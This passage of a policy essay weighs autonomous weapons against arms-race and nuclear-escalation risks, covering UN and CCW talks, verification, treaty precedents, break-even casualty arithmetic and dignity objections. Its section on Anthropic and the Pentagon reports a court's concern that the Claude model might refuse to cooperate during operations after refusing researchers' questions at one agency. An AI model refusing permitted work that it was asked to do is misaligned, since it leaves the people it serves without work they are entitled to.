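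Another reason he gives for differences between countries is that dictators often don't trust their own soldiers. An algorithm can't join a coup or secretly decide to disobey a launch order. An autocrat could therefore automate even if his missiles could survive a first strike, so confidence in second-strike capability can't fully explain the differences. This reason is also hard to reconcile with what Scharre hears from Chinese officers, who want control from the top and are sceptical of AI. Horowitz accepts that autocrats may be sceptical at first, but thinks they could later see robots as a way to keep control at the top.

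These cases illustrate the argument but don't really test it. There are only nine nuclear powers, they keep most of the relevant facts secret, and they differ in many ways besides how safe their missiles are. Horowitz admits that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of what AI will do to strategic stability. He thinks there are logical arguments on both sides. AI might improve stability, for example by recognising a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. His own claim about which countries will take the most dangerous risks is conditional.

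The argument is mostly about AI inside nuclear forces, but it also gives critics of autonomous weapons a better case than the scenario in which two swarms start a war by accident. Even without destroying any nuclear missiles, a conventional swarm could make a rival less sure that its missiles would survive an attack. The rival may then automate its warning systems, adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance permission to fire. Any of these could turn the next false alarm into a war, years after the swarms were deployed and perhaps without any of them having fired.

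Autonomous weapons can raise the risk of nuclear war even if a rival doesn't try to match them. In 2020 Laird predicted that Russia, short of money, wouldn't compete with American autonomous weapons and would rely more on nuclear weapons and very fast missiles instead. He was partly wrong, because the war in Ukraine has led Russia to build huge numbers of drones, some of which may choose their own targets. But a country that can't keep up in one kind of weapon still has good reason to rely more on another. The American military could be very careful with its own nuclear forces and still make nuclear war more likely if its swarms led Russia or China to be less careful with theirs.

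## How far the race has gone and whether agreement could restrain it

If autonomous weapons make war between great powers more likely, that is a reason to want fewer of them, but a ban would reduce this risk only if it changed what the great powers do. If the countries that most fear each other refuse to join, or join and cheat, the danger remains and the countries that obey may be worse defended. A ban that only smaller states joined could still make the weapons harder for warlords to buy, but it would do little to prevent nuclear war. So anyone who uses the arms race to argue for a ban also has to show that governments could agree on one and would mostly comply.

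### What governments are building

In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* also says an arms race is speeding up their development and use. Both organisations are campaigning for a treaty. The race is harder to measure from official budgets, because governments rarely separate autonomous weapons from drones that people steer.

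The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, a little over 1% of its total request, but most of that was for uncrewed vehicles in general. American officials have cited competition with rivals as a reason for buying autonomous systems and drones. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme in 2023, she said it would help to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. She promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but the Pentagon delivered hundreds. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones much faster, partly because America's adversaries were making millions of them a year.

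China does not publish its spending on autonomous weapons. It raised its official defence budget by 7.2% in 2025, to about 1.78 trillion yuan, which by Wallace's measure is faster than normal growth but too slow to count as an arms race. In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon and accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries.

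Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. President Putin said Russian troops received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, for more than $2.6 billion. People pilot most of these, but RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, while a person still decides on strikes. North Korea announced an AI-enabled torpedo in November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

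These governments are clearly responding to each other, but often not to each other's autonomous weapons. Ukraine is adding software to its drones largely because Russia jams their radio links. If Russia gave up autonomous weapons but kept its jammers, Ukraine would still want the software. Hicks wanted autonomous systems to counter Chinese ships and missiles, whether or not those were autonomous. A treaty that limited only autonomy would therefore leave many of the motives for autonomy in place, which would make the treaty harder for governments to keep.

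### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also refuse to supply the technology, as the American AI company Anthropic tried to do in 2026. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the uses of the company's AI model, Claude, while negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. It was the first time the government had publicly done this to an American company under the relevant law.

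Anthropic's objection was narrower than that of most campaigners. It argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, so it could change its mind if they improve. Arkin's moratorium has a similar condition. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports the Pentagon's reply that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. This shows that the Pentagon wanted to make the decision itself, but not that it planned to let Claude choose targets.

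The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to provide its technology only days before he made the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

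Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in Lin's case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, while the appeals court decided that the other law does not. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, since Claude had already refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

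The rulings were about government power over suppliers, not whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets. They show how little one company can do to slow an arms race, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whichever company it likes. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so another supplier with the same doubts now has a strong reason to keep quiet. This somewhat supports Aguirre's fear that competition will weaken safety, though it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has skipped any tests.

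### The October vote

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

This vote almost certainly took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, as the ICRC says in a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Excélsior and The Times of Israel both describe it as a vote of the General Assembly. The ICRC's account fits the timetable, because the committee votes in the autumn and then sends its texts to the full Assembly. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* expected the Assembly to vote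 on another of this year's texts in early December. The difference matters less than it might seem, because every member state belongs to the committee and neither vote is binding.

Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reported that the committee had already passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. That resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Support has since stayed almost the same, while the request has become stronger. The 2023 resolution also named the dangers of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, so governments have at least recognised that the objection is about more than civilians in battle.

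China's position is unclear. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Guardian counted China among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were ready to. China risks little by expressing support as long as Russia and the United States are blocking a protocol.

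### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Its expert group finished three years of work in early September 2026. By then 76 states, including a majority of CCW members (70), wanted negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the group's report. These changes removed its references to predictability, reliability and ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

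That last change matters for the arms-race objection because it leaves out the UN Charter's rules on resort to war. An instrument based on the report could protect civilians on the battlefield without addressing how easily governments go to war. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the November conference, describes the coming talks in similar terms, saying they will clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

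Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, 16 November, by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. According to Løvold, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text offered only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone.

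States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has two years to do this and can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The new wording is still a small advance, because under the previous mandate the group could only "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Now it is supposed to write one, although any member can still block it.

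Reports differ on who was to blame. Løvold names both Russia and the United States. Activists in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also accuse both, though advocacy groups in the same article attribute most of that week's obstruction to Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled while the American delegation looked for a consensus. These accounts mostly fit together, because Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, and its delegation could work for a consensus while still opposing a binding agreement. Russia seems to have done more to obstruct the meeting, but both countries opposed that outcome. Much of the bargaining took place in private, so claims about who objected to which word depend on what delegates said afterwards.

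Other countries may also have welcomed the veto. The Guardian lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of binding law. Turkey had openly stated its opposition in September. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, puts both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Excélsior mentions an October statement in which 50 countries, including France, called human control over the use of force urgent. A government can want human control without wanting a treaty that requires it, which may explain the conflicting reports. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

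### Checking what a drone can do

Even governments that wanted a treaty would have trouble checking whether others obeyed it, because autonomy may be no more than a software setting.

The expert group's definition avoids part of this problem. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore covered even if its crew always steers it. Inspectors would only have to find out whether the drone had an autonomous mode, not whether the crew had used it. But they would still need to read its software, and a government could delete the mode before they arrived and reinstall it afterward.

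The definition also leaves out attacks on a specific group of targets that the attackers themselves have picked, much as the American directive does. That exception is hard to police because the same code can be used both for attacks the definition covers and for attacks it leaves out, as with the Brimstone missile.

Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2, declared at the same meeting that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Turkey has commercial reasons to keep these secret. It also has a military reason, because an enemy who has read a drone's code can learn how to fool it.

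Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggest a way to check individual attacks without inspecting the weapon's software. An army would keep a sealed record of each strike, including the video and the operator's command, and publish only a short digital fingerprint calculated from it. If someone later questioned the strike, the army would show the record to inspectors, who could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it since. This would make it hard to fabricate evidence of a human decision months later. It wouldn't stop an army from faking the record at the time, and it couldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed a button.

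Without such records, a state could break a treaty during a war and others might never be able to prove it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a given attack.

Some agreements work without inspections because cheating would gain very little. An army that secretly kept a thousand autonomous drones wouldn't win a large war with them. But an army with 100,000 piloted drones and hidden software could make them all autonomous in days, and its rival would know this. Both sides might keep preparing for a sudden conversion because they feared one, even if neither had yet cheated.

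### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, but no army had come to depend on them. The ban has no inspections, and soldiers still use lasers that can damage eyes, among others, to measure distances and guide bombs. Even so, no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

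Campaigners like this example because states acted before the weapon spread. But armies gave up little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomous weapons can do things that armies badly want, such as hitting a target after the radio link has failed. States are also running out of time to act before these weapons spread.

Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, because they are cheap and useful and also go off without anyone choosing the victim. When governments failed to agree on a ban through the CCW in 1996, Canada and others negotiated one outside it in 14 months, without the United States, Russia or China. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which never signed it but made almost no use of such mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

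Løvold wants states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch also rejected the American five-year plan, pointing out that governments can agree treaties in 15 months. The main difficulty, though, is that a treaty outside the CCW would avoid the Russian and American vetoes by leaving out both countries.

That matters because a ban can lose members where they most fear a neighbour that never accepted it, as the mine treaty recently did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and all five were out by February 2026. They border Russia, which had never joined and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't allow a country to withdraw in the middle of a war.

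The mine treaty was still well worth having for civilians, because most of its members don't border Russia and their fields have fewer mines in them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might keep those weapons out of many civil wars, but it would do little to restrain an arms race between great powers unless those powers joined.

### Smaller agreements

The ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. An army could still use autonomous weapons against warships, tanks and radars, but not against gunmen in a house or, as in Russell's example, every man in a city. These limits could do a lot to prevent massacres, and the American approval rule for weapons that select people suggests that the US government also considers such weapons a special case.

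These limits would require defenders of autonomous weapons to give up the robots that Arkin hoped would treat people better than soldiers do. They would also do much less to preserve peace than to protect civilians, because they would leave most of Laird's and Horowitz's concerns unaddressed.

An agreement on incidents would regulate how countries operate autonomous weapons without limiting how many they build. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft, which had been harassing each other at sea. Ships had to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and neither side could simulate attacks on the other. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could build. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed something similar for autonomous systems. Governments might agree, for example, on how close an armed drone may come to another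 country's ship, and on whom to call when one strays.

Rules like these are easier to check than a ban, because a captain can measure a drone's distance without knowing who or what is steering it. They would also give him a standard for judging whether the drone was a threat, which existing rules often don't. But an enemy can exploit any fixed rule, including a permitted distance, and commanders might ignore the limit in a serious crisis, when it would matter most.

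Human control of nuclear weapons should be the easiest rule to agree on, because hardly any leader wants to lose control of his own. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. But in 2025 the General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States may still stand by its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop and have had another reason to vote no, since the resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons and nuclear powers often oppose texts that do. Still, the vote shows that nuclear powers can be unwilling to support a rule that some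 of them say they already follow.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control over autonomous weapons at a Pacific summit in 2026, according to the American delegation in Geneva. They would give up little by making a joint promise on nuclear launches, but conventional drone swarms could still make either side fear for its missiles. To prevent that, they would also have to agree to keep armed drones away from each other's missile bases and submarines. Each side could watch for drones near its own bases, but neither would want to reveal where its submarines are.

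## How to weigh lives saved in battle against the risk of a larger war

If an agreement kept autonomous weapons out of some wars, any lives they might have saved there would be lost. Governments therefore need a way to weigh those lives against the risk of a larger war. They also have to decide whether comparing deaths is enough, because some critics would object to these weapons even if they saved lives on balance.

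### If nothing else changed

Guglielmo Tamburrini thinks defenders of autonomous weapons make the comparison look easier than it is. He and Daniele Amoroso argue that the humanitarian case depends on a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") assumption, namely that the weapons won't have much effect outside the battlefield. If governments fought the same wars with machines that shot more precisely, fewer people would die. But if they fought more wars, or frightened a nuclear rival into putting its missiles on alert, the lives saved in battle would be only part of the result.

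Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two rules for all states, one permitting autonomous weapons and one prohibiting them. They conclude that prohibition would have better consequences, because the dangers of an arms race and of weaker nuclear deterrence outweigh the reduced casualties in some battles. They are right that defenders of the weapons can't just assume that saving lives in battle is enough to justify them, and some defenders, like Riesen, openly set arms races aside. But Amoroso and Tamburrini don't estimate how likely or how large the dangers are, so a defender could agree that these dangers count and still think them small. They also concede that purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome probably aren't destabilising, and that states could cooperate to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists without a general ban.

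Amoroso and Tamburrini find some support in law for the wide appraisal, which considers effects beyond the battlefield. The lawyer Markus Wagner had objected that the legality of resorting to war doesn't depend on which weapon a state uses. They accept this for a single attack. If one state sends a swarm against another, the attack's legality depends on whether it was self-defence or had the Security Council's authority. But the UN Charter also commits its members to maintaining international peace and security, and a policy of permitting weapons that make war more likely would conflict with that purpose. This gives governments a legal reason to consider such effects, but not a way to decide how many lives in battle a given amount of peace is worth.

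In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), written for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl makes the related complaint that the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian issues and neglect strategic ones. According to Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, the few people who study problems such as faster decisions and excessive trust in machines receive even less money than the campaigners. The complaint fits the UN expert group, whose 2026 report covered only humanitarian law. It is less fair to the 2015 open letter, whose main argument was the arms race.

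### A break-even sum

Suppose autonomous weapons save S lives in ordinary wars over some period, but also raise the chance of a larger war that would kill N people. If d is the size of that rise, the expected number of extra deaths in the larger war is d × N. The weapons are expected to cause more deaths than they prevent when d × N is greater than S.

To illustrate with round numbers, if the weapons saved 50,000 lives a year, S would be 1.5 million over thirty years. If the larger war would kill 1 billion people (N), dividing S by N gives 0.0015. A rise of 0.15 percentage points in the chance of that war (d), such as from 5% to 5.15%, would therefore add enough expected deaths to cancel the whole saving.

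A rise of 0.15 percentage points would make a great-power war 3% more likely if its probability started at 5%, but 30% more likely if it started at 0.5%. Someone who thinks such a war is already very improbable should therefore find it harder to believe that drones could add 0.15 points.

The sceptical commenter on Aguirre's post offered a more cautious figure for S. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in three decades. The break-even rise then depends on how deadly the larger war would be:

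| Deaths in the larger war | Break-even rise if the weapons save 650,000 lives | Break-even rise if they save 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.65 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 billion | 0.065 points | 0.15 points |
| 4 billion | 0.016 points | 0.04 points |

Even weapons that prevented all of those 87,000 deaths a year would save only 2.6 million people in thirty years. A rise of 0.26 percentage points in the chance of a war that killed a billion people would cancel that. Many of the people saved would be soldiers, so counting only civilians would give a smaller S and a lower break-even point.

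Both S and d should leave out whatever remotely controlled weapons would do anyway, such as keeping pilots safe.

### Aguirre's estimates

Aguirre made his own version of this calculation in 2020. He wrote that a large nuclear war would most likely kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and that estimates of its likelihood over the next few decades ranged from about 0.5% to 20%. He then supposed that autonomous weapons made such a war 10% more likely, raising the probability from 0.5% to 0.55% at the low end and from 20% to 22% at the high end. In the terms used above, d is between 0.05 and 2 percentage points. Aguirre estimated the expected additional deaths at roughly 500,000 to 150 million, and thought it very unlikely that replacing soldiers with machines would ever save that many lives.

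These numbers are poorly sourced. Aguirre attributes the probabilities only to "some current estimates" and doesn't derive the death toll. The 10% is an assumption. When a reader asked for the source of his figure for the economic cost of a nuclear war, around a quadrillion dollars, he called it his own "super rough estimate". Another reader pointed out that experts disagree about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests, and Aguirre agreed. A toll of several billion presumably depends on nuclear winter happening.

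Aguirre's formula also contained an error, which a commenter noticed. The extra deaths should be d × N − S, but his version was equivalent to d × (N − S). With his version, any rise in the risk means more deaths overall, no matter how many people the weapons save (as long as S is less than N). The correct version has a break-even point, where d × N equals S. The error makes little difference to his conclusion if d is 2 percentage points, but it matters if d is tiny.

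At the low end of Aguirre's range, the commenter's figures slightly favour the weapons, which would save 650,000 lives and cause 500,000 deaths. In the middle of the range, he assumed a 10% chance of a war that would kill 4 billion people. A 10% relative increase in that chance would add 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the number of lives saved. He thought the 10% increase too pessimistic, but he accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the weapons' direct effects. This is probably the most useful result of the exchange, because a sceptic who used middling values for everything else would have to believe that Aguirre had overestimated the increase about sixtyfold.

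### What the sum can't settle

Nobody has measured d, and nobody is likely to. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.15% by the usual statistical standards would require more than 300,000 thirty-year periods with autonomous weapons and as many without them, and there have been only a handful of such periods in history. Studies of earlier arms races don't give a value for d either, because they measured military spending in general.

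The weapons could also lower the risk of a larger war. If drones on Taiwan's beaches deterred an invasion that might have become a nuclear war, d could be negative, and a fall of 0.15 points would save another 1.5 million people in expectation. Suppose someone is unsure of the direction, and gives a 60% chance that the weapons raise the risk by 0.3 points and a 40% chance that they lower it by the same amount. On average the risk rises by 0.06 points, which means 600,000 more expected deaths when N is a billion. The weapons would then be worth having if S were 1.5 million, even though they probably make the larger war more likely.

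A guess about a huge disaster can also outweigh almost every other consideration. Someone who counts the future people who would never live if humanity died out might set N at a trillion. A rise of 0.00015 percentage points in the risk would then offset 1.5 million lives saved, and a faster cruise missile or a better radar might plausibly cause a rise that small. Because this method can condemn nearly every weapon, it doesn't help much in judging autonomous ones.

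Ignoring the larger war for that reason would be a mistake, though. Even the lowest probability Aguirre cites for it is one in 200, well above the risks people routinely insure against. S is a guess too. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, both sides can argue only about expected consequences, because the autonomous weapons now in use are relatively simple. A reasonable compromise is to count a rise in d only when critics can explain how it would happen and why this weapon would cause it more than the alternatives would. The fear that swarms could push a rival into launching on warning meets that standard better than general unease about military AI does.

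Even a good estimate of d wouldn't show whether a ban was a good idea, because a ban doesn't necessarily undo the weapons' effects. Suppose the weapons save 1.5 million lives in battle but raise the risk of a larger war by 0.3 percentage points, which adds 3 million expected deaths. The world would be better off without them. But a ban that the great powers didn't join might remove only a tenth of the added risk, preventing 300,000 expected deaths. If it also gave up a third of the lives saved in battle, it would add 500,000 deaths there, for a net increase of 200,000.

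A commenter on the copy of Aguirre's post at LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that a treaty would meaningfully improve how armed forces use machine learning. He feared it would also use up goodwill that governments might need for later agreements on AI. Aguirre replied that international agreements tend to create precedents and mechanisms for further ones. His preferred precedent was the Biological Weapons Convention. Aguirre may be right about goodwill, but a precedent that the main military powers refuse to follow does little to help the next negotiation.

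Comparing lives saved in battle with the risk of a larger war leaves out some harms. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a Human Rights Watch warning that dictators could use robots against their own people without fear of mutiny. They could do so for decades without starting a war. Another reader of Aguirre's post thought that making autocracies more stable might be among the most troubling effects of these weapons. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports a Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that small autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside any military conflict before 2035. Fifty deaths would barely affect the comparison, but they could make people feel less safe in public places.

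### Rules that keep the benefit

The lives saved and the added risk don't have to come from the same weapons. A drone that could reliably pick out fighters in a town where communications are jammed might spare civilians without threatening anyone's nuclear missiles. An underwater drone that follows missile submarines spares no civilians and could weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In principle, states could permit the first and ban the second.

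A weapon that saves lives in battle could also raise the risk of a larger war. Robots careful enough to patrol a foreign city without killing bystanders would make the city easier to occupy, which could encourage an invasion. A government that bought drones for a civil war could later send them to a tense border, and its neighbour would have to plan for that.

Founders Pledge recommends *confidence-building measures* instead of a binding ban. These are modest steps such as exchanging information and agreeing on how to handle incidents. Founders Pledge wants the states most likely to use autonomous weapons to start, possibly in pairs, before anyone tries to include every country. The measures could lower d without giving up any of S. If they halved a rise of 0.3 points, they would save 1.5 million lives in expectation when N is a billion. They would work best against accidents and misunderstandings.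 A hotline won't end a government's fear that a swarm could cripple its nuclear forces.

Founders Pledge paid for talks between American and Chinese experts before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches. It describes the agreement as the product of years of such work. That may be partly true, but a funder has an incentive to think well of its own grants, and both presidents had their own reasons to agree.

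In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Badman and Rajan (2025) focus on a narrower group of weapons, those that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and want rules that reflect how the technology behaves. Such rules might require tests in unfamiliar surroundings, or forbid a system from operating where its training data are poor. They could prevent some wrongful killings and accidental clashes, but they would do little about a weapon that frightens a rival because it works as intended.

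### An argument that could expire

All of this assumes that the weapons save some lives. Many campaigners have denied this, saying that a machine can't tell a civilian from a soldier. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also want a ban and share this doubt, but they warn against basing the case for a ban on it.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), trace the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' main argument, that autonomous weapons can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, to two earlier successes. Campaigners won a treaty against anti-personnel mines in 1997 by making the same argument about mines, and another against cluster munitions in 2008 by comparing unexploded bomblets to mines. Unlike a simple mine, however, software might learn to recognise a child. Rosert and Sauer think machines are unlikely to acquire the common sense of a human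 commander, but if they did, the case for a ban would lose its main support.

Rosert and Sauer also think an argument about civilians makes it easier for states to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only on the high seas, where there are few civilians to hit. They reject the argument's implication that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as nobody else gets hurt.

The objection that autonomous weapons have poor judgement could expire as the technology improves. Tamburrini's earlier chapter, *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016), argued that this poor judgement was an overwhelming reason for a moratorium, meaning a suspension until the technology was mature enough to obey the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini later said that it couldn't justify an unconditional ban. Arkin, the best-known defender of these weapons, wants to build them but also supports a moratorium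 until they outperform soldiers.

Better machines wouldn't remove the arms-race objection, because they could replace more soldiers and frighten rivals more. Rosert and Sauer nevertheless want campaigners to put human dignity first, partly for tactical reasons. They cite surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI, and they expect an appeal to dignity to suit the public's mostly visceral reaction. Such an appeal may help a campaign, but it doesn't show that the reaction is justified, and Horowitz's polling found that fear of rivals can weaken that reaction. In a later paper, *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that people still dispute whether a legally binding agreement is feasible.

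### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro starts from the duties of the person who kills. He argued in 2012 that killing someone can be justified only if it isn't arbitrary, which requires a considered and informed decision. On this view, a machine can't make such a decision because it doesn't understand what a life is worth or what its loss means. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life", calls the position "Prohibitionism", and grants that its premises are intuitive.

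Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that people have a right to be treated as complete and unique human beings, above all when their lives are at stake. An autonomous weapon applies rules that programmers wrote for hypothetical cases or that software derived from past ones. Its target can't appeal to anyone's humanity and has no hope of changing the outcome. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post on what the dignity objection means, quotes a similar argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who draw on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person as a mere object.

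If dignity works this way, saving lives can't justify violating it. Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) describes it as ranking above even the right to life. The same article replies to Asaro that we don't demand moral reflection from other weapons, and that perhaps the people who design an autonomous weapon and authorise its use can do the reflecting. A commander who sends a Brimstone missile to search a valley for tanks may have thought hard about who is in the valley.

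Heyns could answer that the commander hasn't thought about the particular people in the tank. But neither has an artillery crew that shells a hillside thought about the people there, and those people can't appeal to the crew's humanity. A defender of the dignity objection must either condemn much ordinary warfare or explain why anonymous killing is better when a person fires the weapon.

Rosert and Sauer respond to the objection that the dead are dead whoever killed them. They argue that an algorithm reduces its victim to a data point, which matters to the person dying and even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has to carry the responsibility, citizens may stop caring what their army does. The argument about society is stronger than the one about the victim, because a person hit by a missile from a drone usually doesn't know whether anyone chose to target her. But it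 is also a prediction about how citizens will behave, so it needs evidence, and it applies to some extent to remote-controlled weapons too.

Other critics complain that dignity has too many meanings to settle anything. Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists several of them, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. Rosert and Sauer reasonably answer that the laws of war also rely on other vague concepts, namely proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

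Rosert and Sauer say that delegating the decision to kill is unacceptable under any circumstances. That position is harder to defend when the machine saves lives. Suppose that in a certain kind of raid soldiers kill three civilians on average and an autonomous weapon kills one. Rosert and Sauer would have to send the soldiers, and two more civilians would die so that a human could make the decision. Few of the people living there would choose that. The objection is far more persuasive when leaving the decision to a person would cause few extra deaths, for example when the machine's only advantage is that it needs fewer operators.

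One version of the argument does count lives. The lawyer Robin Geiss points out that a soldier may feel compassion and spare someone he could legally kill. A machine that always used as much force as the law allowed would kill that person. The Holy See's delegate similarly said at a UN meeting in 2014 that even an "ethical governor" that obeyed the law would not be enough. Designers could program machines to hold fire more often than the law requires, as Arkin and Riesen hope, but the designers would have to decide in advance whom to spare.

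### Who answers for the machine

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, there may be nobody a court could fairly punish. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it isn't a moral agent, and the people who built or deployed it may not have intended or foreseen what it did.

Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine an autonomous drone that, in tests, mistakes certain civilian buildings for military ones 5% of the time. The programmer releases the software anyway, and the manufacturer, who wants to sell the drone, reports a failure rate of 0.5%. The defence secretary doesn't mention the rate to the troops and tells them only to be very careful near civilian buildings. A commander interprets this advice loosely and uses the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. All four behaved badly,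 but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any one of them with a war crime. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

Even with fewer people involved, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that someone intended the crime or knew it would happen, and that is difficult if the weapon's designers can't explain what it did. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates, and they have little control over a machine that reacts faster than they can.

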